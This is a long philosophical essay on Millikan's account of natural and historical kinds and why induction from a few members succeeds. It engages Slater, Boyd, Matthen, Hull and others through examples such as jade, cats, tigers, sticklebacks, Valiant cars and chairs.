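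This is only weak support for Millikan, because the simulation measures how well a sample shows the size of a category, such as how much of the collection is nephrite. It does not test her claim, which concerns what someone can learn about the other members of a category by looking at one of them. A visitor who infers from one nephrite stone that the others glow is making this kind of inference.

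Random sampling also has drawbacks that the visitor to the collection does not notice. It takes many stones, because a sample of one always shows a share of either 0 or 100 per cent, which in this case is off by at least 35 points. The visitor must also be able to draw from the whole population. Nobody draws cats at random from all the cats in the world; a child meets the neighbour's cat because it lives next door. And nobody can draw from the emeralds that are still in the ground, so in practice the method does not let us infer from past emeralds what future ones will be like.

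The result also holds only for the population that the visitor sampled, because a frequency in a mixed population depends on the mixture, which can vary from place to place. If another museum's jade is one-tenth nephrite, the share that glows there is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so even a careful estimate of 0.65 from the first collection would be far too high. What the visitor learned about nephrite still holds in the second museum, because nephrite has the same structure everywhere.

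Millikan's statement about mere classes is therefore too strong as she words it, but a narrower version holds. If someone generalises about a group from a few members they happened to meet, and the group has no common reason for its likenesses, the conclusion can be true only by luck. The inference from nephrite to jadeite is an example, because the nephrite stones the carver examines are not a random sample of jade, however many there are.

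Godfrey-Smith's division does not quite match Millikan's, though. On Slater and Borghini's summary, a single case is enough when one property depends on another. That fits ether well, but not photocopies, where the marks on a sheet do not depend on one another and the connection is between the sheets. Millikan's account covers both because she asks why the members of a class are alike, and dependence between properties is only one possible answer.

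### Clusters without grounds

In 1998 Millikan wrote that everyone agreed a kind is not natural if it yields inductive knowledge only by accident. Matthew Slater, who co-edited the volume containing Godfrey-Smith's essay, has since questioned what philosophers usually infer from this. According to Martinez's *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds* (2017), Slater rejects what he calls the grounding claim, that natural kinds are valuable for gaining knowledge only because some ground, such as an essence or a mechanism, binds their properties together.

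In its place, Slater proposes that kinds are stable property clusters. The properties in such a cluster are "cliquish", meaning that a thing with some of them probably has the others. This would remain so in a range of circumstances, not just the actual ones. Slater does not specify what keeps the properties together, so he drops the causal mechanisms that Boyd required in his theory of homeostatic property clusters. An enquirer could rely on a cluster whether it had one mechanism behind it, several, or none.

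Slater has a good point, and jade illustrates it. Nephrite and jadeite are each tough because of their own structure. It is only a coincidence that both structures have this effect, but the coincidence will last as long as the two minerals do. All jade is tough, including the next piece anyone digs up, and this would still have been true if miners had found different deposits. A carver who has tested both minerals can therefore rely on the generalisation completely.

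Medicine may contain groups of this sort. Slater and Borghini describe an essay by Neil Williams about rheumatoid arthritis, which doctors at the time diagnosed when a patient had any four of seven features. Two patients could therefore have the disease but share only one feature. The features might turn out to have a common cause. If they did not, Williams thinks it would be implausible to insist that doctors stop treating the condition as one disease.

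Martinez also turns to medicine, but defends the grounding claim. He uses two test cases from academic medicine to argue that grounds help to explain what scientists do to gain knowledge, so a philosophical account of kinds should include them. Diabetes is a simple example of why doctors look for grounds. In both main types, blood sugar is too high. In type 1, the body has destroyed the cells that make insulin, while in type 2 those cells usually still work, but the body responds poorly to insulin. Tablets that prompt the cells to release more insulin help many patients with type 2 but are useless for type 1. A doctor who had tried the tablets only on patients with type 2, and knew only that the symptoms go together, would have no reason to expect them to fail in type 1.

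Someone who knows why the properties in a cluster occur together can also judge when they will stop doing so. For most of Chinese history, nearly all the jade in Chinese workshops was nephrite. A carver who concluded that jade is about 3.0 times as dense as water would have been right about almost every stone. In the eighteenth century, jadeite began to arrive from Burma in large quantities, and the generalisation failed. Slater could fairly say that this cluster was never stable in his sense, since it depended on which mines supplied the workshops. But the carver could not have discovered that by checking more local stones. To judge whether the properties would still occur together if the supply changed, the carver had to know something about why they did so.

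Physics offers a reason why all electrons are alike, although they may seem a better case for Slater. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, and as far as physicists know, an electron has no inner structure that could bind these together. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* counts electrons as an eternal kind, but it explains eternal kinds by a common inner nature, "such as an inner molecular structure", which electrons do not have. In quantum field theory, electrons are alike because they are all excitations of a single field. Nobody knows why the field has the features it does, but Millikan does not need to know this, since a ground only has to explain the likeness.

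### Truth, reliability and explanation

Much of the disagreement depends on what "by luck" means. Someone who says that a generalisation succeeded might mean that its conclusion was true, that the method behind it is reliable, or that there is an explanation of why the method is reliable. Only some of these claims require a ground.

A true conclusion does not require one. Jadeite is hard to break, and the carver who inferred this from nephrite was right.

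Reliability does not strictly require a common ground either. A method is reliable if it would usually lead to true conclusions in the cases where people use it. Random sampling is reliable for any population that meets Thorn and Schurz's conditions. Inferring from a single member to the others can also be reliable without a common ground. If carvers used one piece of jade to judge the toughness of the next, but never its density, their conclusions would always be true. Yet toughness in jade has two grounds, one for each mineral, and no ground that covers both.

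Millikan's requirement concerns what explains the success of an inference from some members of a group to the rest. Random sampling works because of arithmetic and the way people draw the sample, so the members need not be alike for any reason. Neither can explain the success when someone learns about a group from a few members met haphazardly, so the explanation has to come from something about the group. A single structure explains why any piece of nephrite is a guide to any other, but jade as a whole includes two minerals, each with its own explanation, and nothing explains why the two agree. In this sense the carver was lucky, although the conclusion was true and a rule confined to toughness would have been reliable.

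Millikan partly builds this into her 1998 definition of a substance, which requires the possibility of learning from one encounter to be "not coincidental but grounded". Slater could accept the definition but reply that it covers fewer kinds than scientists find useful. They would then disagree more about which groups should be called kinds than about nature.

But a group without a ground is unlikely to support reliable inferences about a wide range of unchecked properties, which is what interested Mill. The carvers' rule works for toughness because someone has already checked toughness in both minerals. It gives them no reason to expect the minerals to agree on the next property anyone tests. If two unrelated minerals had an even chance of agreeing on each new property, they would agree on ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. So when what people learn from a few members keeps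 holding for the others, across many properties nobody had checked before, a common reason is a better explanation than coincidence. Such broad reliability is strong evidence of a ground, though it does not logically require one.

### Hume, and the difference between law and accident

None of this answers someone who doubts that we have any right to generalise at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents this difficulty, which goes back to David Hume, as a dilemma. We generalise on the principle that the cases we have not met resemble the ones we have. We cannot prove this principle by logic, because it could have been false. We also cannot support it by pointing out that it has usually worked so far, because that argument assumes the principle.

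Some philosophers have tried to answer Hume with natural kinds. They can argue that if nephrite is a kind with a fixed structure, then generalising about it is reliable, and that it is reasonable to use a reliable method. In *An Intuitive Solution to the Problem of Induction*, Bassford argues that solutions of this type, which he associates mainly with Howard Sankey and Marc Lange, do not succeed. One difficulty is that the sceptic will ask how anyone knows that nephrite has a fixed structure, or that untested pieces share it. Mineralogists believe these things because of the pieces they have tested, so they have already generalised.

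Millikan does not claim to have a solution. She asks what the world must be like for people to generalise successfully other than by luck, and she can answer that without showing that the world is like that. Her answer still assumes a difference between laws and accidental generalisations, which philosophers often illustrate with spheres. Probably no sphere of solid gold is more than a mile across, but only because nobody has collected enough gold. No sphere of enriched uranium is that large either, but here the reason lies in uranium itself, since that much of it would explode long before anyone finished assembling it.

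In the 1999 paper, Millikan says that a generalisation that is a law holds for a reason, which lies in the natures of the things concerned, not in how they happen to be arranged in history. She admits that she is putting the distinction "intuitively (and circularly)". It is circular because someone who did not already know the difference between a law and an accident would not know what to count as a reason that lies in the nature of a thing. For support, she quotes Boyd's remark that causal powers are no more problematic than electrons once we stop objecting to talk of things we can't observe. This will persuade people who already believe in both, but a follower of Hume might accept electrons because of what they explain and still see no need for powers.

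The argument about jade may not need the necessary connections in nature that Millikan assumes. The American philosopher David Lewis denied that there are any. He held that the laws of nature are simply the generalisations in whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity with strength. Someone who agrees with him can still distinguish a real kind like nephrite from a class like jade. Given the laws, one description of a structure is enough to derive the density and toughness of every piece of nephrite. Doing the same for jade takes two descriptions, one for each mineral, and neither gives any reason to expect the other mineral to be tough.

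## Cats and other biological species

A single description of nephrite's structure is enough to derive the density of every piece, but no single structural description fits every cat. Manx cats have no tails, and Sphynx cats have almost no fur. Apart from identical twins and clones, no two cats have exactly the same genes. Yet a vet who has learned where the spleen is in a few cats can expect to find it in the same place in the next one. If cats share no single inner nature, this inference must succeed for some other reason.

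Millikan reads Hacking as inclined to think that loose kinds, such as species, would not figure in well-developed sciences. She guesses that he assumed a uniformity either follows from the inner nature of things and the laws of nature, and so has no exceptions, or is partly an accident of where things happen to be in space and time. On this reasoning, the uniformity among cats must be partly an accident, because some cats have no tails, and developed sciences do not study accidents. Millikan suspects that Fodor accepted the same two options but concluded that a good science can be about accidents, because there are good sciences of loose kinds.

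Millikan thinks cats are alike because of causal links among them, so each cat has the typical properties because other cats have them. She calls a group of this sort a historical kind. The laws of nature alone do not explain why cats are alike, since a universe with the same laws might have contained no cats. But the likeness is not a coincidence either, just as it is no coincidence that a photocopy looks like its original.

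### How cats stay alike

The most obvious link among cats is reproduction. In Millikan's general description, something like copying has produced the members of the kind from one another or from the same models. For cats, the models are genes from a single gene pool, the stock of genes in an interbreeding population. Cats have both retractable claws and rough tongues because their ancestors had both and passed on the genes for each. No law of nature requires an animal with retractable claws to have a rough tongue. Reproduction also transmits properties that nobody has examined yet.

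Cats also grow up in what Millikan describes as one continuing environment that affects all of them, not many separate environments that happen to be similar. Pet cats, for instance, are tame partly because people handled them as kittens. A kitten that has no contact with people in its first two months usually grows up wary of them. Someone who has met only pet cats may expect a feral cat to have retractable claws and to enjoy being stroked, but only the first expectation is reliable. Retractable claws and tameness have different causes, so they are shared by different groups of cats.

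Reproduction would not keep cats alike for long if every new gene could spread, but Millikan argues that the existing gene pool limits which ones do. Sexual reproduction puts genes into new combinations in every generation, so a new gene can persist only if it works with a great variety of the combinations already there, as she explains in her *Reply to Boyd*. Genes that clash with the rest tend to disappear, which helps keep the species roughly the same. She calls this homeostasis, physiologists' word for how a body keeps its temperature steady.

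The gene that makes Manx cats tailless is a simple example of such a pressure, though not one that Millikan uses. A Manx cat has one altered copy of the gene and one normal copy, and an embryo with two altered copies dies before birth. Imagine an island that starts with only Manx cats. Suppose that they mate at random, that one altered copy always removes the tail, and that it does no other harm. A quarter of the first embryos will have two altered copies and die, a quarter will have two normal copies, and half will have one of each. A third of the kittens born will therefore have tails. After *n* generations, the share of cats without tails will be

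2/(*n* + 2),

which is a half after two generations and a sixth after ten. The altered gene becomes rarer even though no predator or cold winter harms the tailless cats. In this case the gene clashes with a second copy of itself, while Millikan is thinking mainly of clashes with other genes, but the effect on the species is similar.

### Exceptions and vague boundaries

A Manx cat has no tail because it inherited a gene from its parents, and it has claws, whiskers and a cat's digestion for the same sort of reason. Its missing tail is no evidence that it isn't a cat. A sample of ether that boils at the wrong temperature, by contrast, must contain something else, so the chemist checks the flask. Someone who meets a tailless cat should conclude that not all cats have tails, and that the next one probably, but not certainly, will.

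Millikan explains the exceptions in two ways that do not quite agree. In the 1999 paper, she writes that copying is imperfect and environments are not steady. In her reply to Boyd, she denies that bad copying is responsible and points instead to variety in the gene pool and in members' living conditions. The Manx gene fits both explanations, since it began as a copying error but nearly every Manx cat since then has acquired it through accurate copying. Variety better explains the exceptions a learner will meet, because copying errors are rare in any one generation. A human child has only about 70 new mutations among some six billion letters of DNA, and most genetic differences between two people arose long before either was born.

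The edges of a historical kind are also vague. In Scotland, domestic cats and wildcats have interbred so much that biologists cannot classify every animal as one or the other. Millikan takes this point from Boyd (1991), who argues in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that the theory of evolution requires such vagueness, because a new species arises through populations that are intermediate between it and its parent species. He thinks a more precise definition would mislead scientists by hiding these populations. For a learner, the vagueness means only that facts about domestic cats are a less reliable guide to an animal the more wildcat ancestry it has.

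### Species as scattered individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull denied in the 1970s that a species is a class of any sort. Their main reason, as Ingo Brigandt explains in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, was that a species comes into existence at some time, lives in particular places, may change a great deal and can go extinct. None of this is true of a class that could have members anywhere and at any time. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), Hull concludes that species must be individuals if they are to play their part in evolution. On this view, a cat is a part of its species, somewhat as a cell is a part of a cat.

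Matthen objects that if "Benji is a tiger" meant that Benji is a part of the tiger species, people should also be able to say "my hand is a me", which is nonsense. He proposes instead that each population of tigers is an individual, and that the species is a collection of such populations. Calling Benji a tiger then means that he belongs to one of these populations.

Millikan compares species to "big sprawling scattered individuals" and agrees with Ghiselin and Hull that they are not unrestricted classes. She can still hold that species are kinds, because her notion of a substance covers both individuals and kinds. Ryder and colleagues report that she treats the two in parallel. An individual stays the same individual because conservation laws or other causal processes preserve its properties over time, and a historical kind is one kind because causal processes give its members the same properties.

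But parts of one individual need not be alike. A hand and a liver belong to the same body, yet we learn little about livers by looking at a hand. So even if two cats are parts of one scattered individual, that would not explain why we can learn about one from the other. Millikan also needs the fact that reproduction makes the parts of this individual resemble one another.

Millikan disagrees with Hull about scientific laws. Hull held that the names of species "function in no scientific laws", since he took laws to be about unrestricted classes and not about particular things. In his view, there could no more be a law about cats than about Napoleon. Millikan says that a law is just a true generalisation that holds for a reason in the world, and that there are many of these about cats. Lange (1995), in *Are There Natural Laws Concerning Particular Biological Species?*, recalls that Carl Hempel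 and Paul Oppenheim had already used such an example in their classic 1948 essay on explanation, which gave "All robins' eggs are greenish-blue" as a law.

Millikan's answer to Hull does not fit well with her own account of laws, in which the reason for a law lies in the natures of things and not in their arrangement in history. Robins' eggs are greenish-blue because living robins have certain ancestors, which is a historical fact. She can reply that descent is a causal link and not an accidental arrangement, but the reason would still not lie in the natures of robins and eggs. Her theory of kinds needs only the looser sense of "law", in which the generalisation must hold for some reason. Hull could keep the stricter sense and agree that we can learn about one robin's egg from another. His stricter sense also marks a real difference between robins, which might evolve white eggs, and ether,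 whose boiling point cannot evolve.

### Boyd's property clusters

Boyd wanted to show, against Hacking, that a kind can be natural even if no set of properties is necessary and sufficient for membership. Philosophers of language had already described words that apply to whatever has enough of a cluster of properties. Hacking thought that people, not nature, decide which properties go into such a cluster. Boyd replied that in many cases causal mechanisms make the properties occur together, whatever people decide. He called these groups of properties homeostatic property clusters.

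On Boyd's theory, the cluster and the mechanisms behind it define the kind. Scientists have to discover this definition, including how much each property and each mechanism counts towards membership. The mechanisms may work imperfectly, so some members will lack some of the properties, and some things will be borderline cases. Boyd thinks that how closely a definition must match nature depends on what people use the word for. Scientists use "gene" to explain and predict, so they have to fit its definition to the causes they find, but people can define "fish fork" more or less as they please.

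Species are Boyd's standard example. The members of a species imperfectly share many features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and in sexual species gene exchange between populations helps keep these features together. Hacking (1991) replied that such clusters are a natural explanation of Russell's comparison between kinds and neighbourhoods. He added that they arguably let Mill keep the idea of kinds with an almost inexhaustible number of properties.

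Millikan thinks that natural kinds have grounds, and she rejects the idea that they, or the words for them, have definitions of any sort. She thinks that "cat" works like a person's name, which refers to someone without describing them. Her disagreement with Boyd is partly verbal, because his definitions and her grounds are both things that scientists have to discover. But the two theories also give different conditions for membership in a kind. Matthen quotes Boyd as saying, in *Kinds, Complexity and Multiple realization* (1999), that a species is defined by both shared properties and the mechanisms that sustain them. On Boyd's view, then, resembling other tigers helps to make an animal a tiger, whereas Millikan thinks the resemblance is only evidence that it is one.

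The difference matters in an imaginary case that Matthen discusses, in which lightning happens to assemble an animal exactly like a tiger. Millikan denies that it is a tiger, because it has the wrong history. Under Boyd's theory, it has at least some claim to be one, since it has all the properties in the cluster. Millikan's answer fits her concern with learning. A zoologist who dissected this animal would acquire many true beliefs about tigers, but only by luck, because nothing connects its anatomy with theirs. Some of Boyd's allies are close to Millikan on this. Matthen reports that Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, emphasize the mechanisms rather than the shared properties.

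Boyd and Millikan also seemed to disagree about where homeostasis takes place. In a 1989 paper that Millikan quotes, Boyd wrote that some properties in a cluster favour the presence of the others, or that underlying mechanisms maintain them all. Millikan points out this sounds like a process inside each animal. If it were, the same process could produce the same cluster on another planet, and people on Putnam's Twin Earth would belong to *Homo sapiens* without being related to anyone here. Species would be eternal kinds, and their exceptions would be hard to explain. She locates homeostasis in the gene pool instead, where it operates over many generations.

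But Boyd had also written that a cluster has a history and that interbreeding helps define species. Millikan admits in a footnote that she cannot tell whether she is explaining his view or criticising it. In her reply, she says she did not mean to make claims about his clusters in general, and agrees that some may have only eternal grounds.

Millikan objects to the importance Boyd gives interbreeding. Asexual species also stay stable for long periods, and many plant species remain distinct even though they readily form hybrids. The objection is fair, but it also limits her own account. The pressure she describes depends on sex to put each new gene into many combinations, so it cannot explain why an asexual species stays the same. She attributes the stability of species partly to other factors that nobody yet understands well. For asexual species, her explanation has to rely on accurate copying,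 a shared environment and these other factors.

Asked whether a kind can be both historical and eternal, Millikan says that it cannot, because she defines eternal kinds as those with no historical ground at all. Eternal kinds may involve relations, but not relations to particular things. "Satellite" could name an eternal kind, but "moon of Jupiter" could not, because Jupiter is a particular thing. Millikan apologises for having called the grounds of eternal kinds "intrinsic", which had caused some confusion.

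Under Millikan's definition, a historical kind need not have a single origin. In the north-western United States, a new species of goatsbeard has arisen several times since the 1920s, each time through a cross between the same two older species. Plants from separate crosses have no common ancestor within the new species, but Millikan still counts such groups as historical because their members owe their likeness to the same parent species.

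### Gold and the genes of tigers

Matthen doubts that Millikan has found a historical difference between gold and tigers. A piece of gold has 79 protons in each atom at every moment of its existence, and this is a fact in time like any other. Gold came into being some time after the Big Bang. Anyone who says that the kind gold existed before there was any gold can say the same of the kind tiger.

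This is a good objection to the word "eternal" but not to Millikan's distinction. She writes that for eternal kinds, location in time and space "plays no role in explaining the likenesses". Two atoms of gold that formed in different galaxies are alike because each has 79 protons, whereas two tigers are alike because they have common ancestors. This difference remains even if gold and tigers both began at particular dates.

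Matthen has a better point about the word "historical". Aristotle knew that animals have parents of their own species, but he thought that species never change. When philosophers of biology call species historical, they mainly mean that species evolve, and Millikan says almost nothing about this in the 1999 paper. By her standard, even Aristotle's unchanging species would be historical kinds, since reproduction would still explain why their members were alike. She can accept that result, but an account of what we can learn about cats should add that some of it will stop being true as cats evolve.

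Matthen next objects that genes are a more direct cause of a tiger's stripes than its ancestry is. Benji the tiger is striped because of the genes he inherited. If he had received the same genes in some other way, he would still have been striped, whatever his parents looked like. In statistical terms, the genes screen off the parents, which means that once we know Benji's genes, learning about his parents doesn't help us predict whether he has stripes.

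Matthen takes this point to support Michael Devitt's view that species have partly intrinsic essences. Devitt's example is that Indian rhinos grow one horn and African rhinos grow two. Whatever its history, something inside each rhino now makes it grow that number of horns in its environment. In *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, Devitt (2021) accepts that history is part of a species' essence but, against the consensus in philosophy of biology, denies that it is the whole essence.

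Millikan can answer that a ground has to explain why two tigers are alike, not why either has stripes. Someone who has examined Benji and wants to know about a second tiger does not yet know the second tiger's genes. Benji's stripes are evidence about his genes, which are evidence about the ancestors he shares with the second tiger, and those ancestors are evidence about the second tiger's genes and so about its stripes. If we knew both tigers' genes, their ancestry would no longer matter to the prediction, but we would not need to learn from Benji either.

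A defender of intrinsic essences could reply that ether works in the same way, since a chemist who has tested one sample has not examined the molecules in the next. But every sample of ether has the same structure, which accounts for all its typical properties together. Matthen himself writes that tigers have a certain genotype "or disjunction of genotypes". Such a list, like the description "nephrite or jadeite", does not explain why its items have similar effects. Tigers' genotypes have similar effects because they are slightly different copies from the same stock. Descent also explains why the genes for a tiger's stripes occur together with the genes for its teeth, although neither set produces the other.

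Matthen's point about genes therefore does not require Millikan to change her account of why we can learn about one tiger from another. It leaves open whether genes help determine which animals are tigers, which philosophers still dispute. Marion Godman argues in *Scientific realism with historical essences* that real kinds have essential natures, but that these natures can be historical and need not lie inside the members. Devitt (2023) replies to her and to Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau, who also defend historical essences. Matthen raises a difficulty for Devitt too. Tigers may once have had no stripes, and if so, whatever gives them stripes today cannot be what makes them tigers.

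### What selection explains

Natural selection can explain why tigers in general are striped, but Matthen, drawing on a distinction by the philosopher Elliott Sober, denies that it obviously explains why Benji is. Suppose there were once striped and plain tigers, and the plain ones starved because their prey could see them coming. This explains why nearly all living tigers are striped. On Sober's view it does not explain why Benji is, since he would have inherited stripes from his striped ancestors even if the plain tigers had survived. Matthen has argued elsewhere that selection can help to explain an individual's traits, because conditions in a population affect which animals mate and so which ones are born.

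Matthen notices that Millikan's wording fits Sober's distinction. She says homeostasis stops the kind from dispersing, not that it gives any particular tiger its stripes. But the distinction creates a small problem for her definition of a natural kind, which requires one principle to explain why each pair of members is alike. If Sober is right, the death of the plain tigers does not explain why Benji matches another striped tiger. Common descent has to explain that, so pressure within the gene pool cannot be a ground by itself.

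How common a trait is within a species still makes a large difference to a learner. If half of all tigers were striped and half were plain, two tigers picked at random would match only half the time. If 99 per cent were striped, they would match about 98 per cent of the time. Reproduction explains why related tigers tend to match, and selection keeps the proportion of exceptions low. Millikan could distinguish these two roles explicitly and keep both mechanisms.

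### White cats and barking seals

Hacking noted that white cats meet Russell's conditions for a natural kind, although he thought they plainly were not one. Matthen uses the same example against Boyd. Reproduction may keep white cats white, and if it counts as a homeostatic mechanism, Boyd's theory gives no clear reason to exclude them from the natural kinds.

The same example is a problem for Millikan, although Matthen does not apply it to her. Any two cats meet her condition that one principle explain their likeness, so any two white cats meet it, as do any two cats born on a Tuesday. Every subgroup of a real kind therefore meets the condition as she words it.

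Millikan's definition needs revision here. A subgroup should count as a further kind only if its members have some reason to be alike beyond the reason they share with the larger group. Cats pass this test within the mammals, since they share many traits that mammals in general do not, but cats born on a Tuesday fail it. White cats fall in between. Many have inherited the same altered gene, which makes them white and also more likely to be deaf, so someone who finds that one white cat is deaf has a reason to check the hearing of the next. White cats are therefore a very poor kind within a rich one. The revision agrees with Millikan's view that the boundaries of a kind show how far an induction can reach, because most of what we learn from a white cat also applies to black ones.

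Matthen's own main complaint is that Millikan and Boyd attend only to what makes the members of a species alike, when a species can also produce lasting differences among its members. He describes a fish that eats red berries and has become sensitive to red. Males with a red spot attract females and sometimes get them to mate when it does not suit them. Females then evolve to be less sensitive to red, and males evolve larger spots. The sexes end up different because of how they affect each other. Matthen therefore warns against Russell's inference about seals, since we could hear half a dozen males bark and still not know whether females do.

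According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan replied that each sex is a historical kind nested inside the species. On this view, we can still generalise from some males to others. But the sexes are not separate lines of descent, since every male has a mother, and females carry most of the genes that produce male traits. Males share the species' gene pool and whatever makes an embryo develop as a male. Matthen is right that the same history can explain both similarities and differences, and Millikan's definition mentions only similarities. She can use her idea of a template to account for the differences. Someone who knows that voice and colour often vary with sex will listen to a few seals of each sex before generalising.

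Matthen's last case concerns the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In both Japan and British Columbia, sticklebacks have split into larger and smaller forms that rarely interbreed. The splits happened separately, but researchers found in 2004 that fish from the two regions choose mates by size rather than place of origin. Matthen thinks it reasonable to say that fish of the same size belong to one species, even though they diverged from their ancestors separately.

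Millikan declined to say which groups count as species. Artiga, reviewing *Millikan and Her Critics*, reports that she thinks such questions probably rest on philosophical confusion and have no straightforward answer. She did say that the two separate populations belong to one historical kind, because they come from the same parent population, and that each is also a kind of its own. She can let biologists decide what "species" means because she is asking which groups we can learn about from a few members.

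But common ancestry does not automatically explain likenesses that arose after the populations separated. Similar habitats may have produced them, and Millikan's second mechanism requires the same environment, not just similar ones. Another stickleback trait suggests how ancestry could still be responsible. Many freshwater populations have lost most of their armour plates, usually because they inherited an old gene variant from ancestors in the sea, so learning why the fish in one lake have few plates teaches us something about fish in other lakes. If the small fish in Japan and Canada also owe their size and choice of mates to the same inherited genes, what we learn about these traits in one country is a guide to the other for a historical reason. If different genes are responsible, the case is closer to that of jade, which is two different minerals that look alike.

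## Cars, chairs and social groups

Millikan thinks that a mechanic can learn about one 1969 Plymouth Valiant from another for much the same reason that a vet can learn about one cat from another, even though cars don't reproduce. In a 1984 passage quoted in her 1999 paper, she writes that the 1969 Valiants shared everything in the owner's handbook and a good deal more, including the position of the distributor and the shape of the door handles. They were alike because Chrysler built them all from one plan. Millikan stresses that it was the same plan and not just an identical one. If two companies had happened to draw up identical plans, the likeness between their cars would have been a coincidence. Chrysler also got its materials from the same places, and used the same machines and workers, or ones it had deliberately made similar.

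Other causes kept the cars alike after they left the factory. A door handle keeps its shape because of the conservation laws of physics. When a part wears out, the owner usually fits a similar one because garages stock those. Millikan says this depends on economic conditions, which can change. Many American cars of the 1950s still run in Cuba, where for decades owners could not easily get original parts and fitted whatever engines they could find. Two such cars of the same model still have much the same body, but the engine of one is now a poor guide to the engine of the other.

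Valiants even went wrong in the same ways. The fenders tended to rust through on cars not kept in a garage, while the rest of the body lasted much better. The ball joints in the suspension wore out fairly early, but the engine was unlikely to burn oil before 100,000 miles. These unplanned faults follow by natural law from the shapes and materials that the factory reproduced, and from the roads and the weather. Someone who finds rust in the fenders of one Valiant therefore has good reason to check the fenders of the next, even without knowing why they rust.

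Slutsky (2010), in *Confusion and dependence in uses of history*, argues that a thing's history affects its behavior only through its present properties, a point much like Matthen's about a tiger's genes. A fender rusts because of its steel, its shape and the water on it, and an identical fender with a different origin would rust just as fast. On his view, history explains only how properties are distributed, and it does so for eternal kinds too. For example, the next lake we test will probably contain water, for reasons that go back to the formation of the Earth.

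The answer to Matthen applies here too, because a mechanic who has seen one rusty Valiant does not yet know what steel the next one contains. The example of the lakes also fits Millikan's account. One lake on Earth helps us predict what is in another because the lakes share a history. The boiling point of their water does not depend on that history.

Matthen doubts that the Valiant can teach us much about tigers, because branding helps to settle which cars are Valiants. Matthen imagines that Chrysler sold a slightly modified version in Australia as the Dodge Dingo. An enthusiast who rebuilt a Dingo to match a Valiant exactly, badges included, would still not own a Valiant. But if Chrysler then copied the enthusiast's changes late in the 1969 model year, the resulting cars would be Valiants, even though the car they were copied from was not one. Brazilian counterfeiters who copied the Valiant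 exactly and used its name would not be making Valiants.

These judgements seem correct about what the cars may be called, but a mechanic could ignore most of them. If the counterfeiters copied everything, down to the grade of steel, the counterfeits' fenders will rust like those of the originals. On Millikan's account, the counterfeits and the genuine cars then belong to one real kind, whatever anyone may legally call them. If the counterfeiters copied only the shape and used cheaper steel, we can learn the shape of the counterfeits from the genuine cars, but not how long the counterfeits will last.

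### Chairs and Californians

Chairs are alike too, but more roughly, because they don't all follow a single plan. Millikan gives two reasons why they are alike. Designers make chairs to fit human bodies and to suit what people find practical and attractive, and people are much alike in these respects because they belong to one species. Most designers also start from earlier chairs that already met these requirements. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* adds that function often supports copying, since people keep reproducing things that have worked well.

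So when someone offers to bring a chair, we know roughly what to expect. The seat will probably be about 45 centimetres from the floor, and one person will be able to carry it. We can't predict its colour or whether it has arms. The two causes also differ in how widely they make chairs alike. If two peoples had invented chairs separately, the seats would still be at similar heights because both peoples have human legs, but we couldn't expect the carving on the backs to match.

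McDonald's restaurants, another of Millikan's examples, are more like the Valiant than chairs are, because one company keeps them alike. Californians are a weaker example of a real kind than chairs. Millikan says that they might form "a very rough or vague historical kind", because many have copied their habits from one another and the same social and physical surroundings have influenced them. Most of what is true of Californians is true of people in general, so it gives no reason to treat them as a separate kind. But schools in California hold earthquake drills, for example, so if one person who grew up there knows to get under a table when the ground shakes, the next one probably does too.

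Millikan counts all these groups as real kinds, and places them on a long continuum from kinds a science could study to kinds there is little to learn about. She thinks few historical kinds are fit for a science, because the members of most share few interesting properties or share them too irregularly. Most also don't belong to a higher kind that supplies a template, so someone studying a new sort of furniture doesn't know in advance which determinables will be constant, the way a zoologist studying a new species does.

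These reasons fit chairs better than they fit the Valiant. Car models belong to a higher kind with a good template. A mechanic who finds the distributor in one car of a new model knows where it is in all of them, and a workshop manual contains hundreds of such facts. If there is no science of the Valiant, it is probably because few people need to know these facts, and they matter only while the cars are on the road. Whether a kind is fit for a science therefore seems to depend partly on what people find worth knowing, though whether it is real does not.

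### Elder's copied kinds

Crawford Elder objected to Millikan's treatment of individuals, but his theory of artefacts draws heavily on her work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on artifacts, members of his copied kinds have three features that go together: a distinctive shape or make-up, a proper function, and a historically proper place among other things. They have their proper function because some mechanism copied things of that shape when they performed successfully. Cats' whiskers and floor lamps both qualify. Cats inherit whiskers because whiskers help them feel their way in the dark, which they do from a particular position on the face. People copy floor lamps from household to household because the lamps give light, and the lamps stand in a certain relation to the other furniture.

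Elder uses the theory to argue that artefact kinds do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. A carpenter intends to make a chair, but the history of chairs has already determined most of what the carpenter will do, or as Elder puts it, "shapes his shaping". Elder admits that some familiar groups do not qualify, such as neckties, which do not seem to have a proper function. Millikan can include them, because in her account function often helps to keep a kind together but need not. People have copied neckties from one another for generations, so someone who has learned to knot one can knot the next.

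Millikan welcomes Elder's examples, which include household screwdrivers and the mating displays of sticklebacks, but objects to how he describes them. She reads him as defining a copied kind by a type of history, so that anything with the right sort of shape, function and past would belong, even if it had no connection with the other members. Such kinds would have no natural boundaries, she argues, because the possible shapes, functions and histories "merge imperceptibly into one another". A series of possible tools runs from a screwdriver to a chisel, each slightly different from the last and suited to a slightly different job. Millikan made a similar argument in *On Swampkinds* (1996) about living things that might come together by chance. A series of possible objects leads, molecule by molecule, from any one of them to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower.

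This objection does not apply to chemical elements, because there is no possible element between gold, with 79 protons, and mercury, with 80. There are no such gaps between possible tools. The gaps in a real toolbox exist because people have made and copied only a few of the possible designs, so a description that leaves out this history also loses the boundaries. Millikan accepts that species have vague edges, but she objects that Elder's kinds would consist entirely of borderline cases.

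The objection holds if having the cluster of properties is enough to make a thing a member of one of Elder's kinds. Epstein (2012), in *Review of Creations of the Mind, ed. Margolis and Laurence*, finds it unclear whether membership depends on those properties, on copying relations to other members, or on both. If copying relations are required, then Elder's screwdrivers are the ones that people have copied from one another, and he and Millikan agree. The remark about history shaping the carpenter's work suggests this reading.

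Epstein also thinks that artefacts are more varied than Millikan-style theories allow. Perhaps the word "watch" applies to anything that does a certain job, whatever its ancestry, but that doesn't tell us what we can learn from one watch about others. A mechanical watch and a quartz watch do the same job with different mechanisms, so opening one is little help in repairing the other. Their straps are alike, however, because watchmakers copied them and made them to fit human wrists.

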